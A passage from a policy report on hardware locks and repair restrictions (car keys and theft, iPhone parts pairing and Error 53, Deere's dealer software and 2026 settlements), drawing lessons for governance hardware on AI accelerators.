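These prices are for different things, so they don't show a trend. Almost all of the last price is for knowledge packaged so that the user doesn't need it. A gang that steals ten cars with a €5,000 device has spent €500 on each.

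### Theft as an export business

Vehicle theft in Britain has risen after a long decline. *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, a 2025 study by Glantz, Williams and Greig for the security think tank RUSI, reports that thefts rose by 75% in a decade. Professional Security puts the resulting total at about 130,000 vehicles a year, costing the economy about £1.77 billion. The study also attributes an 82% rise in car insurance quotes since 2021 to theft, which seems a lot for one cause. At its conference on vehicle theft, RUSI (2026) again put the cost above £1.7 billion.

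The people stealing cars have changed too. NVCRP's *Vehicle crime then and now what it means for policing* dates the rise from about 2014 and links it to organized groups that use relay devices, the internal wiring and the diagnostic port to steal valuable vehicles to order. In The Times' *The hi-tech crime gangs who can ship a stolen car abroad* (2025), Elijah Glantz, the RUSI study's lead researcher, described gangs with "shopping lists" of models and technology specific to each. So in Britain professional thieves have become more productive, and the spread of knowledge from seasoned thieves to casual ones that the Home Office review feared has mostly not happened.

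Much of the demand for stolen cars is abroad. Business Motoring's *Thatcham Research uncovers global routes fuelling UK vehicle theft crisis* (2025) describes how Thatcham Research, the British insurers' vehicle research centre, and the national vehicle crime intelligence service traced stolen cars to the Democratic Republic of Congo, the United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica and Georgia. Insurers paid out £640 million in 2024.

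According to Honest John's *International scale of UK's stolen vehicle problem revealed* (2025), 52% of the vehicles that the intelligence service intercepted were luxury models and nearly eight in ten were SUVs. These proportions are consistent with theft to order, although interceptions are not a random sample of thefts. A shortage of spare parts also contributes to the trade in stolen vehicles. Thatcham's Richard Billyeald argues that British cars are already very secure and that improving them further will not prevent thefts, because the remaining thieves are well-funded gangs. Thatcham wants more effort to disrupt the shipping routes.

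Theft figures from Canada give some support to that view. The Équité Association, the insurers' anti-crime body, counted about 70,000 stolen private vehicles in 2023, many of them bound for export through the port of Montreal. The number fell to about 57,000 in 2024, and by roughly another fifth in the first half of 2025, after police and border officers stepped up searches of shipping containers. The locks on cars already on the road had barely changed. But several other things changed in those years, including the criminal law, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to the port searches.

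### Who may make a new key

If only franchised dealers can authorize a replacement key, every driver who loses one has to go to a dealer and pay the dealer's price. Farmers have the same complaint about tractor repair software that only dealers can use. The United States and the European Union both allow vetted independent locksmiths and repairers to get the codes.

The American version is a registry run by the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit in which car makers, repairers and locksmiths cooperate. Applicants must pass a background check and show that they run a genuine, insured business. They can then get key codes, PINs and immobilizer reset information from participating car makers. For each job, they must check the customer's identity and right to the vehicle and keep a record. Locksmiths make each request under their own registration and for a particular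 car, so investigators can later look up who asked for the key to a stolen one.

The European scheme is called SERMI, after the "security-related repair and maintenance information" it controls. Under EU rules adopted in 2021, an accredited inspection body approves the business and then separately approves each employee who will handle security functions. Applicants must do a legitimate kind of vehicle work, carry liability insurance and have no relevant criminal convictions. Approved employees identify themselves to the car maker's system with a personal digital certificate. Unlike NASTF's registry, which is an industry arrangement, the European scheme is backed by a legal obligation on car makers to open their systems to approved independents, so they can't reserve the work for their own dealers.

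In 2017 federal prosecutors in San Diego charged members of a motorcycle gang based in Tijuana, Mexico, over the theft of about 150 Jeep Wranglers. The gang had been getting replacement key codes for particular Jeeps from the manufacturer's own database. Investigators checked the requests for nearly 20 of the stolen cars and found that all had come through one dealership in Cabo San Lucas, Mexico. It was a franchised dealer, the kind of business that vetting schemes assume they can trust. The log identified the source, but by then the gang had taken the cars across the border, and apparently no one had been alerted when a dealer in Mexico kept requesting keys to cars in San Diego.

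A stricter system could have compared each request with the car's country of registration, or limited the number of requests per dealer. These checks would be easier for AI accelerators, which have far fewer owners than cars and are kept in known buildings. But checking the customer's identity, a locksmith's main safeguard, would achieve little when the lock is meant to constrain the customer.

Both schemes also fail to cover tools that create keys without contacting the manufacturer, because they govern only access to the manufacturers' systems. A locksmith who uses those systems pays for access and leaves a record, but a thief could avoid both with the kind of tool that Bokslag's work implies is possible.

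### Laws against the tools

Lawmakers have responded by targeting possession of the tools, but an honest locksmith and a car thief may own the same device. Older British law made it an offence to go out equipped for theft, so in practice prosecutors had to show what the article was for. Glantz, Williams and Greig list legislative loopholes among the reasons manufacturers are losing an expensive arms race.

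The British government responded with a clause in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The clause would make it an offence to possess, make, import or supply an electronic device where the circumstances suggest that somebody will use it to steal a vehicle, with a maximum sentence of five years. People with a legitimate reason, such as locksmiths, would have a defence, but they would have to raise it themselves. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the end of 2025.

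Canada acted before Britain. In June 2024 its Parliament made it an offence to possess or distribute an electronic device for the purpose of stealing a car, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, which protects locksmiths better than the British wording does but makes convictions harder to get. Neither law can easily be enforced against sellers in other countries, so the laws will probably, at most, raise the risk for people who carry the devices and perhaps the price of the devices.

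## Paired parts in the iPhone

Parts pairing binds a replaceable part to one device by serial number or key, so that the device rejects, limits or flags a swapped part. Apple has a good security reason to pair the iPhone's fingerprint sensor, but it also pairs screens, cameras, batteries and back glass, where the benefit to the owner is harder to see. Pairing screens and batteries affects far more repairs than a car immobilizer does, because phone screens often crack and batteries wear out, while drivers seldom need to replace a key.

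### What the fingerprint sensor has to prove

Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, splits its work between two parts. The sensor only scans the finger. The Secure Enclave compares the scan with the fingerprints the owner has enrolled and decides whether to unlock the phone or approve a payment. On its way between them, the scan passes through the phone's ordinary processor, which also runs apps and which an attacker might control. Apple protects the scan with the factory key that each sensor shares with its own Secure Enclave:

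1. To open a connection, each side makes up a fresh random key and sends it to the other, encrypted under the factory key.
2. The two fresh keys together establish a session key.
3. The sensor encrypts its scans with the session key and adds a code that exposes any alteration. The processor forwards the data but cannot read it.

A simple challenge and response proves only that the right part was present at the time of the challenge. In the iPhone, every scan has to come from the right sensor. Governing hardware would need something similar, because an accelerator that challenged its controller only at power-on might not detect it if the owner unplugged the controller an hour later.

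Without the factory key, a thief could replace the sensor with a device that sends a recording of the owner's fingerprint or tries thousands of artificial ones. A dishonest repairer could fit a sensor that keeps a copy of every scan. Even then, a fake sensor could not report a match itself, because the Secure Enclave does the matching. Apple also requires the passcode after a restart and before anyone enrols a new finger, so an owner whose sensor fails can still use the phone.

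Apple binds the phone's storage to its main chip differently, through encryption. Each main chip contains a unique key, which the Secure Enclave generates during manufacture and which Apple says it cannot see. The phone encrypts its files with keys that depend on this one, so the files are unreadable if somebody moves the storage to another phone. An attacker has no yes-or-no check to bypass, because the second phone lacks the key. But encryption protects only the data, and would not by itself stop anyone from erasing the storage and reusing it.

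### Error 53

If an iPhone doesn't recognize its fingerprint sensor, ignoring that sensor's scans is enough to protect the owner's fingerprints. For a while, Apple's software disabled the whole phone instead.

Some working iPhones and iPads stopped working and displayed "Error 53" when their owners connected them to a computer to update or restore them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018) dates the first cases to before February 2015. Cipriani (2016) reports that the error seemed to affect the iPhone 6 and 6S and their larger versions after shops without Apple's approval had repaired the Touch ID sensor. According to a repairer's account published by iFixit, a US company that sells repair parts and campaigns for repair laws, the phone checked for a signal from its original sensor during the update and disabled itself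 if it found none. It did not check whether other parts were genuine.

When The Guardian reported the problem in early February 2016, Apple defended the error. AppleInsider's *Apple acknowledges 'Error 53' glitch, says it's part of Touch ID security* quotes the company as saying it came from "security checks designed to protect our customers". Techlicious reports Apple's concern that somebody could use a substituted sensor to reach fingerprint and Apple Pay data. That concern explains why the phone should distrust the sensor, but it doesn't explain the timing of the error. A thief who had fitted a false sensor could have avoided the error by not updating the phone through a computer.

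About two weeks later, Apple apologized and released software that revived the phones, saying the error came from a test that should never have reached customers, according to BetaNews' *Apple says sorry for iPhone Error 53*. People who had paid for a replacement phone could get a refund. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Fixes iPhone ‘Error 53’ with New iOS 9.2.1 Release* notes that the revived phones still would not use the new sensor, which left their owners without Touch ID. Apple's security argument supported blocking the sensor, but not disabling the whole phone.

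Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, took Apple to court over what it had told owners whose devices had been repaired outside its network. In stores and on the phone, staff had led at least 275 customers to believe that such a repair left them with no right to a free remedy, and an Apple web page had implied the same from December 2015. Apple admitted that this was misleading, and in June 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay A$9 million. The court declared that a repair by somebody else does not in itself cancel a customer's legal guarantees. After the ACCC told Apple about its investigation, the company offered compensation to about 5,000 affected Australians. The court did not rule on whether a maker may disable a phone because of a repair.

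Apple could disable only the fingerprint reader because owners want it to work. An accelerator bound to its controller would have to stop working entirely if the pairing failed, like a phone with Error 53. Operators whose controllers failed for innocent reasons would then lose the use of their accelerators, as iPhone owners lost the use of their phones in 2015.

### From faces to back glass

Face ID, Apple's face recognition, has a security design similar to Touch ID's. A camera unit projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them to make a depth map. It digitally signs the images and depth maps and sends them to the Secure Enclave. To make fakes harder, it also varies the order of the captures and projects a pattern specific to the device. For years only Apple could replace this unit and keep Face ID working, according to Android Authority.

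A faulty paired part can also cause problems beyond its own function. iPad Rehab's *iOS 18 and the Ongoing Battle with Parts Pairing* describes an iPhone that kept restarting because a drop of water had damaged its flood illuminator, part of the face recognition hardware. The repairer thought disconnecting or replacing the part should have fixed the phone, but Apple's restrictions left the owner with few options.

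Pairing is looser for screens. TechFinitive's *Is the iPhone 16 Apple's most repairable phone?* explains that the screen has a serial number, which the phone checks against its own records. Apple's technical reason for this check is calibration. Its repair manual *iPhone Introduction* says that the factory sets calibration values for each individual display, camera and light sensor. A phone using the old screen's values might show slightly wrong colours on the new one. That is a fair reason to suspend True Tone, which adjusts the screen's colours to the light in the room, until the phone has the right values, but a weaker reason to make those values hard to get.

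| Part | What ties it to the phone | What happens after a swap without re-pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint sensor | Secret key shared with the Secure Enclave | Disabled: no Touch ID (and for a time no phone, after an update) |
| Face ID camera unit | Signed data and a device-specific pattern | Disabled: no Face ID, though the front camera can still take photos |
| Rear camera | Calibration data | Degraded on most models, disabled on the iPhone 18 Pro |
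| Screen | Serial number and calibration data | Degraded on older models, mostly flagged since the iPhone 16 |
| Battery | Identity stored on its circuit board | Flagged as an unknown part |
| Back glass | Identity check added with the iPhone 16 Pro | Flagged until configured |

Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* has a surprising entry for the iPhone 18 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026. It warns that the camera on these phones will not work until the owner finishes the repair in software or restores the phone. On other models, an uncalibrated camera may only perform less well. Apple gives no reason for the difference. It may be connected with the new main camera, which uses six tiny moving blades to change the size of its opening (Chamberlain, 2026, *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye*). Even so, owners would be better served by a camera that still worked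 but took slightly worse pictures.

### Apple lets owners re-pair parts

Apple has sold parts and shared its repair methods with the public since 2022. At first, customers had to give the phone's serial number when ordering, and at the end of the repair they had to contact an Apple representative, who completed the pairing. Apple would pair only parts bought from it, so it would not pair a working screen from a scrapped phone of the same model.

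In April 2024 Apple (2024) announced that iPhones would accept used genuine parts and calibrate them on the device. It also dropped the serial number requirement for most parts orders and said that future models would accept used fingerprint and face sensors. Apple said its engineers had worked on this for two years. The announcement came soon after Oregon restricted parts pairing, and Pixel Envy's *Apple Says Used iPhone Parts Will Be Permitted in Device Repairs* attributes the change to regulation. Both accounts may be true, since Apple could have started the work because it expected such a law.

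The resulting tool, Repair Assistant, arrived with the iOS 18 operating system that September. When the phone detects a replaced part, the user can finish the repair in its settings. If the phone has Wi-Fi, enough charge and the latest version of iOS, it then installs the part's calibration data. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18 Includes 'Repair Assistant' For Configuring Genuine Apple Replacement Parts* (2024), the tool works on the iPhone 12 and later. It handles four kinds of part on the iPhone 12 and 13, five on the 14 and 15, and six on most models since the 16. Only the iPhone 15 and later officially accept parts from another phone.

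The owner can therefore pair a replacement part at home without asking a dealer, but depends on Apple to keep the service running. If Apple ended the service, the phone might keep working with its existing parts, but no further repair could be completed.

iFixit tested the system repeatedly over the next two years. Its first attempts on the iPhone 15 were "a little buggy", as iFixit's *An Update on iPhone Repairability Scores* puts it, but almost any repair using parts from an identical phone could restore full function. It raised the iPhone 15's score for ease of repair from 4 out of 10 to 7. On the iPhone 16 the process was seamless, and that model also got 7. The scores of the iPhone 12, 13 and 14 did not change, because harvested and aftermarket parts still left those phones without some functions.

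The iPhone 16 Pro no longer switches off True Tone or automatic brightness after an owner replaces the screen, even if the new screen did not come from Apple, according to iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies*, which credits the state repair laws. iFixit's *The Science Behind Scratchgate* reports that new Apple parts calibrated without trouble on the iPhone 17 Pro of 2025. iFixit had not yet tried third-party parts on that phone, but expected them to work based on the two earlier generations.

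*iPhone 17e Teardown Reveals an Upgrade 16e Owners Can Actually Use* describes a test on two cheaper models, the iPhone 16e and its 2026 successor, the 17e. iFixit put the main circuit board of a 16e into a 17e, and Repair Assistant accepted everything around it except the Face ID camera unit, which could still take photos but could not run Face ID. The same week, iFixit found that it could swap the fingerprint sensors of Apple's MacBook Neo laptops, so Apple evidently can let owners replace a biometric sensor when it chooses to.

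By contrast, the parts supplier REWA reports in *iPhone 17 Pro Parts Swap* that Face ID kept working after swaps between an iPhone 17 Pro and a 16 Pro. The report is hard to trust because REWA also describes a phone alert about the back glass, which according to Apple doesn't need Repair Assistant on the 17 Pro.

By late 2026, some of the worst obstacles to repair were physical. The screen's plastic frame tore on three of the four iPhone 18 Pro models that Chamberlain's team opened. Chamberlain (2026) reports in *iPhone Duo Teardown* that the folding iPhone Duo is the most repairable folding phone iFixit has taken apart, but that its inner screen is still very hard to replace and Apple charges $999 for a new one outside warranty.

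### Moving chips and copying identities

Prices like these create a market for cheaper parts that the phone will accept. Apple charges $120 for a back panel with magnets for wireless charging, after a credit for returning the old one, while many independent suppliers sell an equivalent for about $20. Some repairers take genuine parts from broken phones. Others buy new parts from independent factories, but those parts need an identity the phone recognizes.

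One source of such an identity is the old part itself. A technician can move the small chip that identifies the original screen onto an independent maker's screen. Suppliers also sell screens built to pass Apple's check and tools that rewrite the data stored on a battery. REWA tested several of these products after Apple released iOS 26.1 on 3 November 2025. Because it sells to repair shops, REWA's *iOS 26.1 Screen Pairing* is partly an advertisement, but it also reports what stopped working:

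- On the iPhone 12, 13 and 14, REWA's own screens passed Repair Assistant, and the phones recorded them as used Apple parts.
- On the iPhone 15 and 16, the same kind of screen passed only if the phone still had its original front sensor cable, as did a screen with a transplanted chip. REWA found no way to make a replacement cable pass.
- On the iPhone 11, warnings about screens from other makers came back after disappearing in the previous version.
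- Replacement batteries that used the original battery's circuit board still raised no warning.

The iPhone 16 had been on sale for about 14 months by then, so suppliers took at most that long, and possibly much less, to produce a screen it would accept.

These products succeed because the phone checks a chip's identity but detects little about the part around it. REWA's battery first showed 87% health, the figure stored on the old circuit board, and then 100% after reprogramming. The same tool could presumably make a worn battery look new. Similarly, if an accelerator only checked that its governing hardware had a genuine identity chip, an owner might move that chip to a board that measures nothing.

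A secret key prevents some of this. Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it, but to imitate a fingerprint sensor, a counterfeiter would need the key that the sensor shares with one particular phone. The workarounds in REWA's tests were for screens and batteries, and a fingerprint sensor from another phone did not work even after Apple had fixed the Error 53 software. Demand probably matters too, since far more people need a new screen than a new fingerprint sensor, and those who lose the sensor can type a passcode.

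Keys also do not prevent someone from moving the genuine part. A technician who transfers the original sensor to a new screen transfers its key as well. This is harmless in a phone, where the sensor still works.

The other weakness is Repair Assistant. Apple built it to let honest owners re-pair used parts, and suppliers responded with screens that it misidentifies as used Apple parts. Apple can respond with another update, as it apparently did when it tied the sensor cable to the iPhone 15 and 16, years after designing them. Car makers could not update the ciphers built into their transponders. Apple also has unusual leverage over people who want to avoid an update, because Repair Assistant requires the latest software. A data centre's operator would have good reason to refuse an update that tightened a lock on its accelerators, so the accelerators would have to make old firmware unusable.

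### Safety, fingerprints and theft

Apple calls pairing critical to "the privacy, security, and safety of iPhone". Its argument is strongest for fingerprint and face sensors, because a false one could expose the owner. Repairers can accept that argument and still object to how Apple applied it. Error 53 disabled much more than the sensor, and before 2024 the rules prevented independent shops from installing genuine sensors as well as false ones. When Apple made the Face ID unit replaceable in the iPhone 16, it kept the protection but changed who could authorize a replacement, so the need for a secure check had not justified reserving that authority for Apple.

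Safety matters most for batteries, since a badly made one can catch fire. Owners have good reason to want a warning about an unknown battery, and a warning leaves the phone usable. But the pairing check cannot establish that a battery is safe. If the phone accepts the circuit board from the old battery, it gives no warning about new cells attached to that board, even unsafe ones. It may also warn about a good battery from another maker. iFixit calls such messages "scary warnings" and counts them among the ways that makers discourage repair.

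Apple's argument about theft is newer. Activation Lock stops anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's account, but thieves can still sell the phone for parts. In 2024 Apple extended the lock to parts. If a phone detects that a replacement part came from a device that is locked or reported lost, it restricts the part's calibration. Apple said that customers and police had asked for the feature, but its announcement gave no figures on how many stolen iPhones thieves take apart.

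Refurbishers object that the lock affects phones whose previous owners forgot to sign out as well as stolen ones. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, told iFixit that in a locked device "every single part within the device has been condemned to death". This is somewhat overstated, since Apple says an uncalibrated part may still work on most models, though less well. It is true of fingerprint and face sensors, and of the iPhone 18 Pro's camera. PhoneArena says the lock also wastes materials by making it harder for recyclers to reuse devices.

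A customer who unknowingly gets a stolen, locked screen from a repair shop can't claim warranty service for it, and can't trade in the phone until somebody unlocks the part. Apple tells such customers to go back to the shop. A dealer in stolen parts who can change a screen's identity can presumably avoid the lock, so it may hurt the owners and small repairers who rely on Apple's official process more than it hurts thieves.

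## Deere tractors and the dealer's software

Deere & Company, the American maker of John Deere tractors, restricted repairs for years without needing a secret key in every part. Many electronic parts in its machines need software before they work, and only Deere's dealers had the program that could load all of it. The restriction was mostly in this program, which authorizes new parts, rather than in the parts. Anyone with a copy of the program could bypass the restriction, and Deere could lift it without changing its tractors, as it agreed to do in two legal settlements in 2026.

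### A new part and a dealer's laptop

Separate ECUs control a large tractor's engine, transmission, hydraulics and other systems, and they exchange messages over the machine's internal wiring. A mechanic can bolt in a replacement when one fails, but the new unit may arrive without the software or settings for that machine. Someone then has to load the right files and often calibrate the unit. Until then, the tractor may not run, or may run only at reduced power. Some emissions faults also put the tractor into a restricted state that farmers call "limp mode", which someone has to reset after the repair.

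Deere's dealers do this work with Service ADVISOR, a program that connects a laptop to the machine. It reads and clears fault codes, runs tests, calibrates equipment and loads software. It also gives technicians Deere's database of solutions to known problems, which includes a help desk staffed by Deere engineers. Owners and independent repairers could get only a reduced version, Customer Service ADVISOR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, alleged that this version could not reprogram ECUs, gave incomplete diagnostic access and left out the troubleshooting database, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The farmers who brought *Lloyd Family Farms v. Deere* (2022), an early class action, alleged that dealers' contracts with Deere also barred them from sharing the full software.

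This is looser than Apple's pairing of fingerprint sensors, since a dealer can configure a suitable replacement for any tractor of the right model. But the difference doesn't help a farmer with a dead ECU in a field until the dealer arrives.

### What farmers paid

Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, has one chance each spring to sow and spray his corn and soybeans. He told NBC News in 2025 that he struggled every year to get his Deere equipment to do the job, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). A breakdown at such a time costs more than the repair, because late planting or harvesting can reduce the crop. According to DRG News (2025), the FTC's complaint lists this loss along with higher spending on repairs and parts, and the farmer's own labour, which the restrictions left idle.

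The technician's visit could also be expensive for the work involved. In 2017 the technology site Motherboard quoted Kevin Kenney, a Nebraska campaigner for repair laws, as saying that after an independent mechanic fitted a new transmission, the tractor could not leave the shop until a Deere technician came to plug in a computer and authorize the part. He put the charge at $230 plus $130 an hour.

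Estimates of what repair restrictions cost farmers vary widely. *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (Neeley, 2026) reports that Russell Lamb, the economist who worked for the farmers suing Deere, put overcharges at between $190 million and $387.3 million. If that covers January 2018 to August 2025, when he filed his report, it comes to between $25 million and $51 million a year. US PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, estimated in 2023 that repair restrictions cost American farmers $1.2 billion a year in excess repair bills and another $3 billion in lost working time. PIRG's figures cover all makers and extrapolate from a small survey. Even if Deere accounted for half of the excess repair bills, its share would be more than ten times Lamb's annual figure. Lamb's estimate is probably the better guide to what farmers overpaid for repairs, because Deere's experts could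 challenge his method in court, but it leaves out crops lost while farmers waited for repairs.

Farmers who disliked the terms had few alternatives. Deere controls more than half of the US market for large tractors and combines, according to *Deere Right To Repair FTC Complaint* (2023), an earlier request for the FTC to act. The FTC's own case concerned a narrower market for "restricted repairs", its term for repairs that need a fully functional repair tool. Only Deere had the information to build one. According to the FTC, Deere's internal documents showed that it saw the restrictions as a way to sell more parts, because a farmer who has to call a dealer for the software tends to buy the part there too.

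### Deere's reasons

Deere has long argued that access to the software is different from access to a spanner. It had four main concerns:

- **Emissions.** A diesel engine's software reduces its power if the system that cleans the exhaust fails. Some owners would rather disable that system than repair it, and a tool that can reprogram the engine could help them do so.
- **Safety.** A wrongly programmed combine harvester can injure the people around it.
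- **Theft.** Large machines stand unattended in fields, and the electronic lock that stops a thief from starting one is of little use if anybody can buy a tool that resets it.
- **Liability.** A buyer of a used tractor might blame Deere for damage caused by somebody else's software.

These risks are real, but they are a better reason to limit what a tool can do than to reserve it for dealers. The US Environmental Protection Agency told the National Farmers Union in 2023 that the Clean Air Act was no reason to keep independent repairers from fixing equipment. Deere's dealers also earn money from repairs, so their exclusive access protected their income whether or not it protected anyone else.

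The court never decided whether the concerns excused the restrictions, because Deere settled before trial. The settlement with the FTC shows which restrictions remained after negotiation. Under the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, owners and independent repairers can reset an engine after an emissions shutdown "in connection with repair". They can also disable and reset any electronic lock, immobilizer or security function where a repair needs it. The tool still checks who the user is and whether that person may see a particular machine's details, and Deere can require a repairer to have the owner's consent.

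The order covers any person or business that wants to repair Deere equipment in the United States. Deere can't vet them, and they face no equivalent of the background checks that car locksmiths must pass.

The access is mainly to software that Deere supplies. An owner can reinstall the official software on a new ECU, but Deere does not have to hand over the rights to it or help anyone write a substitute. A similar limit could be useful for governing hardware. A re-pairing tool that could only return an accelerator to its approved state, with a genuine controller attached and official firmware installed, would let operators make repairs without releasing them from the rules. A duty to let owners disable any lock that blocks a repair would be harder to reconcile with governance, because the operator would decide when the lock was blocking one.

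### Copies of the dealer's tool

In March 2017, Jason Koebler reported in Motherboard that American farmers were buying altered copies of Deere's dealer software on invitation-only forums, much of it from Ukraine and elsewhere in Eastern Europe. They could get Service ADVISOR, the files to program an ECU, and the drivers for the cable that connects the laptop to the tractor. With these, they could diagnose a fault or authorize a new part without a dealer.

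The weakness was at the re-pairing layer. Nobody needed to break a tractor's cryptography, because the dealer's program already did what the farmer wanted, and the sellers of pirated copies had removed its access controls. A program that thousands of dealer technicians carry on laptops is also hard to keep secret. Once it leaked, the cost *m* of using it on each further machine was small, though a copy presumably becomes less useful as Deere releases new models. Buyers also had to trust an anonymous seller with the software that controls a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

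Some of this became lawful shortly before Koebler's report. US copyright law forbids breaking a digital lock on copyrighted software, even by the owner of the machine it runs on, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. Deere opposed an exemption for vehicles, arguing that buyers get an implied licence to operate the software for the life of the vehicle. In October 2015 the Librarian allowed owners of cars, trucks and tractors to get past these locks for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, starting a year later. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the condition that owners do the work themselves. The exemptions do not cover selling the tools, which is a separate offence that the Librarian has no power to waive, so a farmer could lawfully get past a lock using a tool that was illegal to sell.

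At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2022, an Australian researcher who calls himself Sick Codes showed that he had taken full control of the touchscreen consoles drivers use to operate several Deere machines. He demonstrated this by playing a farm-themed version of the video game *Doom* on one. He had also gained access to a large store of logs meant for authorized dealers. The method took him months to develop and required direct access to the console's circuit board, so it was much less convenient than a copied laptop program. But it showed that Deere's control over the console could be defeated through ordinary software weaknesses that a determined owner could find.

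Most farmers used neither method and instead called the dealer or bought machines with fewer electronics. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, an article on the 2026 settlements, links to an earlier 404 Media report of booming demand for a new tractor without electronics. Buyers of AI accelerators who dislike a lock might likewise choose a supplier that does not fit one.

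### The machines from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied Agrotek, a Deere dealership. They took 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters priced at about $300,000 each, a source at the business told CNN. The troops took some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and the dealership could follow them by GPS. When the thieves tried to use the harvesters, they found somebody had locked them remotely.

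At least at first, the lock defeated well-organized thieves who had unlimited time. CNN's source said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to get around the protection, and that the machines would bring in some money even if sold as spare parts. The result of the consultants' work never became public.

Many people outside Ukraine enjoyed the story, but Cory Doctorow, a critic of locks that work against owners, found it worrying because the same command would work on a harvester in Iowa. If a maker or dealer can disable a machine after selling it, a hacker who breaks into their systems can too, and a government can order them to do it. Nothing suggests that Deere has disabled a paying customer's machine over a repair, but before 2022 most buyers had probably never considered that it could.

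It is also an awkward precedent for locks on AI chips because it depended on communication. The machine has to receive a command, and a thief who expected one could disconnect the antenna. Under CNAS's operating licences, an AI chip would eventually stop if its owner disconnected it, but it would also stop if the issuer's servers went down permanently, whereas a harvester in Iowa would keep working without Deere's servers.

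### Two cases, one judge

Farmers began suing Deere in 2022, and the courts combined their cases before Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois. The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued in the same court in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined them the next month. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against bringing the case and later said that the agency had "rushed to court" and disrupted settlement talks.

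Deere's main defence was that it could not monopolize repairs because independent dealers sell them. Judge Johnston rejected this in June 2025. He reasoned that Deere controls who can enter the repair market by deciding who may have the full tool, and that it profits through parts. Deere also argued that farmers knew the terms when they bought. He answered that even farmers who knew about the restrictions might not have been able to work out what they would cost over a tractor's life. The ruling rejected Deere's second attempt to end the case early, but Deere could still have won at trial.

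Deere settled with the farmers on 6 April 2026 and with the FTC and the five states on 8 July, in both cases without admitting wrongdoing.

| | Farmers' class settlement | Settlement with the FTC and five states |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $99 million fund for farmers, less fees and costs | $1 million to the states for their costs, nothing for farmers |
| Access to repair tools | Ten years | Ten years from the day the judge signs |
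| Farmers' own claims against Deere | Given up, unless the farmer opts out | Unaffected |
| Position in early December 2026 | Preliminary approval, with a final hearing due on 19 January 2027 | Filed, and listed by the FTC as pending |

### The $99 million

The fund is for the more than 200,000 farmers who paid a dealer to diagnose, maintain or repair qualifying large equipment between 10 January 2018 and 18 May 2026. The farmers' lawyers told the court that it equals 26% to 53% of the overcharges Lamb estimated, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical antitrust settlement. They also warned that an appeal court might reject the case's legal theory that a single brand's repairs form a market.

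The lawyers' comparison uses the whole fund, but farmers will not receive all of it. *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide by Farm Action, which campaigns against concentration in agriculture, notes that lawyers' fees could take up to $45 million and litigation expenses up to $6 million. If both reached those limits, at most $48 million would remain, or $240 each if 200,000 farmers shared it equally. In 404 Media's article, Willie Cade, a longtime campaigner for farmers' repair rights, estimated about $395 each, assuming that roughly $79 million would remain. Either payment would be less than a dealer's bill for a moderately complicated repair. Actual payments could be higher because only farmers who file a claim get one, and they will vary because the formula counts the hours of dealer labour on each farmer's equipment. The formula does not count parts, where Deere made much of its money,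 but farmers who stay in the class give up their claims over parts too.

Cade also objected that Deere holds the labour records on which the claims depend. Jared Wilson, a lead plaintiff who turned against the deal, then checked those records for his own farm and 12 others in six states. He reported missing invoices, duplicates, and repairs listed under farmers who had already sold the machine, according to Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*. He asked the court for corrections and at least 90 more days. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December 2026, which was also the last day to object or opt out. Claims are due by 31 December.

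In a 53-page objection, Wilson's farm had already argued that the settlement would stop farmers from challenging Deere together "for a generation". Wilson also hinted that the farmers' lawyers had served their own interests, but Judge Johnston wrote in August that Wilson had offered no evidence. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the judge then repeated his preliminary approval and found "no obvious reasons to doubt" the settlement's fairness.

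### Parity with dealers

Deere's settlement with the FTC requires it to give owners and independent repairers repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. The FTC's list includes reading and clearing fault codes, restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown, and "pairing" new electronic parts, which used to require a dealer. Deere must also provide the means to replace and reprogram ECUs, calibrate equipment and search its repair solutions. It has until 31 December 2026 to provide some capabilities, including offline reprogramming, which matters in fields without a signal.

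Deere can charge for access on "fair and reasonable terms". The order lists seven factors for judging a price, including what dealers pay after discounts, what other makers charge and whether farmers can afford it. Deere's dealers must promote the tools even to customers who do their own repairs, and may not retaliate against those customers.

For future tools, the duty begins when more than 50% of Deere's US dealer locations have access. Ferguson explained that a tool that widely available is past the pilot stage and likely to affect competition. Deere could avoid the duty by keeping a tool at or below the threshold, and its routine reports need to list only new tools that have crossed it. But the FTC can ask for additional reports and inspect Deere's records, and withholding a tool from half its dealers would annoy the businesses Deere relies on to sell its machines.

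The exceptions are fairly narrow. Deere may keep sales, marketing and record-keeping software for its dealers, and it can ask the court for more time if it has good cause. Another exception covers an engine supplier, named in the order only as "Company A", whose engines are in a few Deere models. Until that company agrees, Deere need not offer independent repairers certain functions for those engines, including reprogramming, but it must use its "reasonable best efforts" to get the agreement. A server has parts from many more suppliers than a tractor does, and a rule that binds only the accelerator's maker could leave a similar gap wherever another company's firmware is involved.

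### Whether it will hold

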